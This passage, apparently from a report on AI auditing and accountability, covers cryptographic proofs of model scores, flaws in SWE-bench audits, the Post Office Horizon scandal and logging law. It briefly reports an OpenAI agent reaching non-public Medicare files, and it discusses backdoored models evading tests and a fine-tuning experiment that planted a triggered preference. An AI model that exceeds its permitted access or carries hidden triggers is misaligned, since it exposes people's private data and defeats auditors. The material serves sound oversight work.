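$$v = \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(S))$$

where θ stands for the committed weights, S for the auditor's texts, f for the model's calculation, ℒ for the chosen measure and v for the score. Because the trainer commits to the weights before seeing the texts, it cannot tune the model to them. A trainer who fails, retrains and tries again has already seen the questions, so the auditor needs new ones for each attempt.

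The auditor can use the same method for other measures. To measure fairness, it could subtract the model's loss on one group's texts from its loss on another's. To look for signs of memorization, it could ask for the loss on a single passage.

Liang and colleagues report that proving a score on 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer has to do this only once per model.

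These times cover only the model's main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately, on artificial numbers in arrays of the right size, and then added up. They did not time a complete proof of a real model's score. A text of 512 tokens is very short for a test, and if each text took 50 seconds, a test with 1,000 of them would take about 14 hours. Like most such proofs, this one applies to a fixed-point copy of the model, whose score could differ slightly from the original's.

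zkLLMPoT does not prove anything about how a model was trained, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title. The certificate would be just as valid for a stolen model or one trained on pirated books, and a model with a backdoor would get its normal score unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a general guarantee of safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

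*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does not need a separate set of test questions. It records how much the loss on the training data rises after each of a series of small changes to the weights. The loss tends to rise less for models that do well on new data than for models that have merely memorised their examples. In the paper's experiments, the measure flagged overfitted and backdoored models that had passed an ordinary accuracy test.

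Proving this measure for the image classifier VGG-11 took about 89 minutes, while proving every training step would take an estimated 118,671 hours. But the method assumes that the training data is authentic, and the link between this measure and performance on new data is mainly empirical. For the two types of model with provably undetectable backdoors, no measure that a computer can calculate efficiently could reliably detect the backdoors.

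### The SWE-bench Verified audit

A proven score is useful only if the test measures what people think it measures. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has 500 problems based on real bugs in open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests.

OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original contained unfair problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of them, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4%:

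| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct repair does not need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the hidden tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but gave the function another name would fail. In another, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

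The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. It still amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, even a perfect programmer would score no more than 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

The audit also found a problem that raises scores. The faults and their repairs are public, and many developers train on public code. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce an original repair or exact details of a description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a setting that the tests required but the description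 did not.

A proof that a model scored 80.9% on this test would be correct but could still mislead a buyer, because some good repairs were marked as failures and some successes came from memorized answers. Committing to the weights first would not rule out memorization, because the model could have learned the answers before the commitment. A searchable record of the training data, like the tape in Training Witnesses, could help show whether it had.

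OpenAI had an interest in the result, because faulty tests lower its models' scores, but it also published evidence that its own model had an unfair advantage. It recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. It withdrew this recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

By then, scores on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 faulty problems, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Even careful reviewers can disagree about how good a test is. The engineers considered overly lenient tests, which accept incomplete repairs, the main fault in 9.4% of all the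 problems, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%.

### What evidence of quality requires

A valid test accepts every correct answer and rejects incomplete ones. Both benchmarks failed to meet this standard because they reused tests that programmers had written to check one particular repair. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing models, and it favours keeping the problems private. Writing new problems takes more work, and private ones are harder for outsiders to check. An independent reviewer could examine them under a confidentiality agreement, and the test's owner could publish a commitment to show that nobody changes them afterwards.

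The test must also cover the intended use. Suppose the bank tries 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no wrong decisions. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, but only for applications like the ones it tested. The result does not apply to a form that somebody has altered to trigger a backdoor, or to customers in a country where the bank has not lent before.

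A narrow test can also miss damage elsewhere. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on specialist text lowered the loss on biomedical writing from 1.32 to 0.99, but such training raised the loss on the kind of text the model was originally trained on from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical writing would have certified an improvement.

Even the instructions that precede a conversation can change a test's result. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and began every training example with a sentence identifying the model being trained as ChatGPT. When they began the test questions with the same sentence, 98% of the answers mentioned wolves. The figure was 13% without the sentence and 1% with a sentence that named a different model. Testers should therefore use the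 finished product's instructions, and try others as well.

Some faults will appear only after release, so the bank has to keep checking. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan et al.) recommends restricting which files and networks a model's software can reach, and keeping central logs of what it does. Warning signs include unexpected network connections and new files. These measures can expose malicious software packaged with a model and limit the damage it does, but a loan model with a backdoor would not trigger these warnings, because approving loans is what the model normally does.

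The bank would have to monitor the decisions themselves, for example by comparing approvals with later repayments and looking for nearly identical applications that received opposite answers. Unpaid loans may take months to show up, and by then the bank may have replaced the model several times. If it stored the model's hash with every decision, it could tell which version approved the bad loans and use that version's provenance record to look for the cause.

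## Who answers for the result: the Horizon case, an AI agent incident and logging law

Knowing which version of its model approved the bad loans doesn't tell a bank who must explain those decisions, who is entitled to the explanation, or who pays for the losses. These are questions of accountability. Computer scientists usually call a system accountable if its logs expose any machine that departs from its program, but in ethics and law, accountability means that a person or organisation must answer to somebody and bear consequences. The British Post Office used records from its Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of people, and for years nobody answered for the faults in the software.

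### Accountability as fault detection

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes an accountable system as one that keeps a tamper-evident record with undeniable evidence of every machine's actions. The paper's system is for networks whose machines have different owners. Each machine signs its messages and keeps a hash-chained log of what it sends and receives. Any other machine can request the log, replay it on a reference implementation (an agreed copy of the program), and compare the results.

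For example, a server has 10 units of storage to lend. It lends 5 to one customer, then lends 8 to another before getting the first 5 back. Each customer receives a signed reply that looks normal, but the two replies together show that the server has lent 13 units. If the server logs both loans, the replay fails at the second, because the reference program would have made that customer wait. If the server leaves out one of the loans, that customer can use the signed reply to prove that the log is false.

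PeerReview treats silence differently, as grounds only for suspicion, because a machine that doesn't respond may be withholding information or the network may be slow. Other machines can stop dealing with it until it responds.

In *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010), Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues extended the method to unmodified programs. They run the program inside a simulated computer that records every input and its exact timing. They tested this on the online game Counterstrike, whose players can agree on one copy of the game and replay each other's logs. Recording lowered the game's frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 megabytes of log per hour. They examined 26 real cheats from online forums and concluded that replay would detect all of them.

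For 22 of the 26 cheats, this was true only of the existing version. A player could move an aiming program to a separate device that sends false mouse movements to the game. The log would then show an improbably good player, and the replay would succeed.

Both systems define a fault as a departure from the reference program, so their audits miss bugs in that program, just as a replay check misses faulty training code. They also miss false inputs. In an example from PeerReview, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a heavy gale, and a checker would need a second station or a satellite image to detect the error. PeerReview also cannot catch people who exploit a badly written rule. For example, if a shared storage network lets its members choose how much space to contribute, a member can contribute none without breaking a rule.

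These systems can prove which machine deviated from the agreed program, but not which person must answer for it or whether the program was reasonable to run.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes between liability, which mostly concerns who must pay for harm, and answerability. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum is among the writers it cites for the second idea. In 1996 she warned that society's growing reliance on computers was eroding accountability, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists the four barriers she identified:

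- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is responsible for a bad outcome.
- Bugs: developers describe errors as unavoidable, as if that excused any particular one.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine as though it could be morally responsible.
- Ownership without liability: companies own and sell software but disclaim responsibility for it in their licence terms.

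Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies this list to a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had bugs, but blaming them alone would have excused the manufacturer for removing the hardware safety locks used in earlier models and for at first denying that an overdose was possible.

A provenance record helps most with the first barrier. If everybody who supplies data, changes code or approves a release signs for it, an investigator can find out who did what. It is harder to divide the responsibility among them. For the BLOOM-176B bug, a good record would identify the optimizer that DeepSpeed supplied, but it would not settle whether DeepSpeed's developers or the team that chose the optimizer should have caught the fault. The record also doesn't change the licence terms, so a developer who signed the faulty code may still owe its users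 nothing.

### The case for cryptographic records

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes the most persuasive argument that cryptography can help. It considers decisions whose rules have to stay secret. For example, a tax authority cannot publish how it chooses whom to audit, because cheats would adapt. But a woman selected for an audit may suspect that an official picked her out of spite. Even if the authority published the rule, she could not tell whether the authority had followed it in her case.

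Under Kroll and colleagues' proposal, the authority would publish a commitment to its rule before the tax returns arrive. For each decision, it would also publish commitments to the data it used and to the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule to that data gives that outcome. The woman could then check that the authority had fixed the rule in advance and applied the same rule to her as to everyone else.

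If she sued, the court could order the authority to open the commitments and could check whether the documents it received were the originals. If the authority had destroyed the means of opening them, the published commitments would still prove that there had been evidence to lose. Under US federal rules, if a party loses electronic evidence in order to keep it from the other side, the court may presume that the evidence was unfavourable.

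Random decisions need extra care, because an official could try different seeds until a friend wins. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of a US lottery association who installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. Their main example is the State Department's lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Each applicant could enter a short number on the form, so that the applicants and the department produce the random numbers together, as a bank and its supplier could for a training run.

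These methods establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker announced its rules beforehand and applied them consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may still be bad policy, and that proving a program matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful.

In 2011 the State Department cancelled that year's visa lottery results because a programming error had drawn about 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. If the department had committed to the faulty program, a proof that the program ran would still have been valid. The department held a new draw, which was fairer to most applicants but hard on the roughly 22,000 people who had already been told they had won.

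Kroll and colleagues also argue that designers must plan for accountability from the start. This is convincing, since no court can order an agency to open a commitment it never made. But their proposal relies on a court or regulator with the power to demand the evidence. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a Max Planck Institute for Informatics talk abstract on a similar protocol, likewise states that the technology's benefits depend on good organisational practice.

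### How Horizon's records convicted branch operators

Fujitsu supplied Horizon to the Post Office, which introduced it in branches from 1999. Self-employed operators called subpostmasters run most of these branches. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference.

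Subpostmasters had to submit a balanced account to keep trading, so some who could not explain a shortfall signed accounts that hid it. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting, and others faced charges of theft. The Post Office, the supposed victim, investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself. More than 700 prosecutions appear to have resulted from Horizon's failures, according to *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025).

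A bug named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington shows how software could create a debt. In 2015 a subpostmaster there tried to record £8,000 in cash received by her branch. The screen froze, she pressed Enter several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The system therefore showed £32,000 received, leaving a shortfall of £24,000 in the branch's accounts.

A hash-chained log would have preserved all four entries. Replaying her keystrokes with the same software would probably have produced the same four entries, so an audit like the one used for Counterstrike would have supported the false debt. The error becomes obvious only when somebody compares the entries with evidence from outside the branch's log, such as the sender's record of a single £8,000 delivery.

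In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled on the Horizon software in *Bates v Post Office*, a group action by 555 claimants. He found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. He also found that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, that its replacement still had a significant number of defects, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was much better.

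The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if someone at the branch had entered it. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that such changes were possible.

A better provenance record would have helped a great deal with the remote changes. If each subpostmaster and each Fujitsu engineer had signed entries with a separate key, a court could have told their entries apart. An anchor held outside the Post Office and Fujitsu would have exposed later deletions. For several years, Fujitsu's log of its most powerful user accounts recorded when staff logged on and off, but not what they changed.

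### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on computer records to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, just as Horizon was reaching Post Office branches. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the current approach to the 1999 Act.

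A defendant could challenge the presumption, but only with evidence of a fault. Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log that described faults and their symptoms, but subpostmasters could not see it. Even in the 2019 case, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it. *The Data Bill*, a Computer Weekly article by a member of the House of Lords, says that defendants in criminal trials had to explain to a jury what was wrong with Horizon when they could point only to the shortfalls themselves. The Post Office could obtain information through Fujitsu but had no matching duty to reveal what might be unreliable.

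The same article points out that software suppliers commonly refuse in their contracts to promise that a program will be free of errors. A supplier could therefore decline to vouch for its software while a court presumed that the software had worked.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping some form of presumption. Courts deal with bank statements, phone records and speed-camera readings every day, and trials would slow down if an expert had to vouch for each machine. The old rule was also a weak safeguard, since a witness could say that a computer had seemed to work normally without knowing much about its software. A compromise would keep the presumption for routine records and lift it when a defendant disputes the software's output. The prosecution would then have to disclose the software's known faults and history of changes, which a good provenance record would make fairly easy.

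Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* sought views on the presumption from January to April 2025. In September 2026 the government's website still listed it as a closed call for evidence. That label normally changes once the government has responded, so a formal response had probably not appeared. After the public inquiry into the scandal published the first volume of its final report, the Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reported that the presumption still applied and called for urgent reform.

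The presumption that a computer worked properly is harder to defend when the computer uses machine learning. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* considers both the 1984 rule and its replacement outdated, because the justice system now uses AI to identify suspects and to produce witness statements and crime reports. A face-recognition model that names the wrong person may be working as its developers expected, since they know it makes a certain share of mistakes. A court should therefore ask how often the model errs on images like the one in the case, because presuming that it worked properly doesn't establish its error rate.

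### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

Investigating such an incident usually requires two sets of records. A web server can log the time of each request, the network address it came from and the file requested. The agent's operator can log the instructions the agent received, the text the model produced and every request the agent sent. The server's log may show that somebody fetched a file, but a network address rarely identifies the agent or its task. The operator's log can identify both, but the operator controls it, and the government will not ask for it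 until it knows that something has happened. Investigators can also check the two logs against each other, as PeerReview uses a customer's signed reply to check the server's log.

An outside anchor would expose any later rewriting of the agent's log, but it does not ensure that anyone reads the log. OpenAI discovered the access at least a month after it happened, and the government learned of it after that. To shorten those delays, a company would need to monitor its agents' requests as they happen and have a deadline for telling the people affected.

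Existing law on data breaches does not fit this situation well. Australia's scheme is written mainly for the organisation that holds the personal information. When that organisation suspects a serious breach, it has 30 days to assess it and must then notify the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. But when an outside company's agent opens the files, that company may be the first to know. A reporting rule for AI agents should therefore also apply to their operators. It should require them to monitor their agents, because a deadline that starts only on discovery gives a company a reason not to look.

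Responsibility may also be shared. If a portal leaves private files reachable without a password, its owner has made a mistake too. A detailed log of the agent's requests could help an investigator judge who was responsible by showing whether the agent followed an open link or got around a barrier.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These duties apply to providers, who develop the systems or have them developed, and to deployers, who use them in their work.

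Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

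Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Article 21 gives authorities access to the provider's logs on a reasoned request.

None of these articles requires tamper evidence. A provider could keep its log in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, so it doesn't cover a provider that rewrites its own log. The Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, but an authority must first discover the falsehood, and an anchored hash chain would make that much easier. A technical standard could require tamper evidence, and providers that follow the Act's official standards are presumed to comply with the matching rules.

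A dispute may last for years, and a deployer that keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum may delete the evidence before a rejected applicant finds a lawyer. Under the Act, the period should also suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a lender must keep its logs for as long as customers can sue.

These logs cover a system's operation. The history of its training belongs in the technical documentation, which providers must keep for ten years. This documentation includes information about where the training data came from, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An investigator would need the version or hash of the model to connect a bad decision to the model's training history, but Article 12 does not expressly require every log entry to include either.

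An agent built on a general-purpose model may not count as high-risk. A separate rule, Article 55, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

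### An audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on audits instead of logs. An employer may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one:

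$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The law does not set a passing mark, so the employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a rejected candidate might use the published figure as evidence.

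An audit of this kind measures results directly, which a log of events does not, but it gives little information about individual cases. A candidate who learns that the ratio is 0.60 still does not know why the tool rejected her. To find out, she would need the record of her own application.

The law also leaves employers to judge whether it covers them, because it applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools. But outsiders cannot tell which ones do, so the law is hard to enforce against them.

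### What has to be added to a record

For a record to support accountability, somebody must have a duty to answer for the result, and the people affected must be able to get at the evidence. There must also be a standard of conduct to judge the evidence by, a forum that can hear the case, and a remedy. The two laws provide these to different degrees:

| Requirement | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New York City's Local Law 144 |
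|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Provider and deployer | Employer or employment agency |
| Access | Authorities can demand logs; people affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation | Anyone can read the audit summary |
| Standard of conduct | Rules on data, accuracy, human oversight and security | An annual audit, with no required score |
| Forum | National authorities and courts | A city department and courts |
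| Remedy | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

A signature can help identify who is responsible, and frameworks such as SCITT make it hard for a signer to disown a statement. But the key may belong to a junior engineer who had no say in the release. A law or contract has to name the organisation that answers for the product, whoever signed the files. In the Horizon case, Fujitsu ran the software and the Post Office relied on its output in court, so each could point to the other's share of the responsibility.

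What the evidence means depends on the standard of conduct. A bug in an accounting program is not always a sign of negligence, because all large programs have bugs. It is much worse to know about a bug and keep prosecuting people over shortfalls it could have caused. Dated records are especially valuable here because they can establish who knew about a fault and when.

A forum needs the power to question people, because documents do not show why somebody made a decision. The Horizon inquiry sought oral evidence from the lawyer who headed the Post Office's legal department during the 2019 litigation. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, she declined, and the inquiry's chair had no adequate means of compelling her because she was a foreign national living abroad. He could still compare her written statement with many documents from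 the time. In June 2026 her professional regulator referred her to a disciplinary tribunal over the refusal, and the tribunal certified that there was a case to answer.

Fines do not compensate the person harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, will let some people claim compensation. It treats software as a product, and if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The English presumption that computers work correctly puts the burden on the other side. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help someone whose only loss was a job or a loan.

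Remedies for people convicted in Post Office software cases have been very uneven. More than 100 people convicted in Horizon cases had won ordinary appeals by May 2024, when Parliament passed a law that overturned about 900 convictions. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that forensic investigators found a reasonable likelihood that Capture, an earlier Post Office program, had also caused shortfalls. By February 2026, however, no conviction linked to Capture had been overturned, and the government was still sending those cases through the ordinary review process.

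One of these cases was Patricia Owen's. She was convicted in 1998 of stealing £6,000 and died in 2003. In early 2026 her family was still waiting for the Court of Appeal's decision. Campaigners in the House of Lords object that Capture's users cannot be expected to have kept their documents for over 25 years. An independent archive of the program, its known faults and each branch's accounts would have given those users evidence to take to court. It would also have helped the Post Office identify any real thefts.
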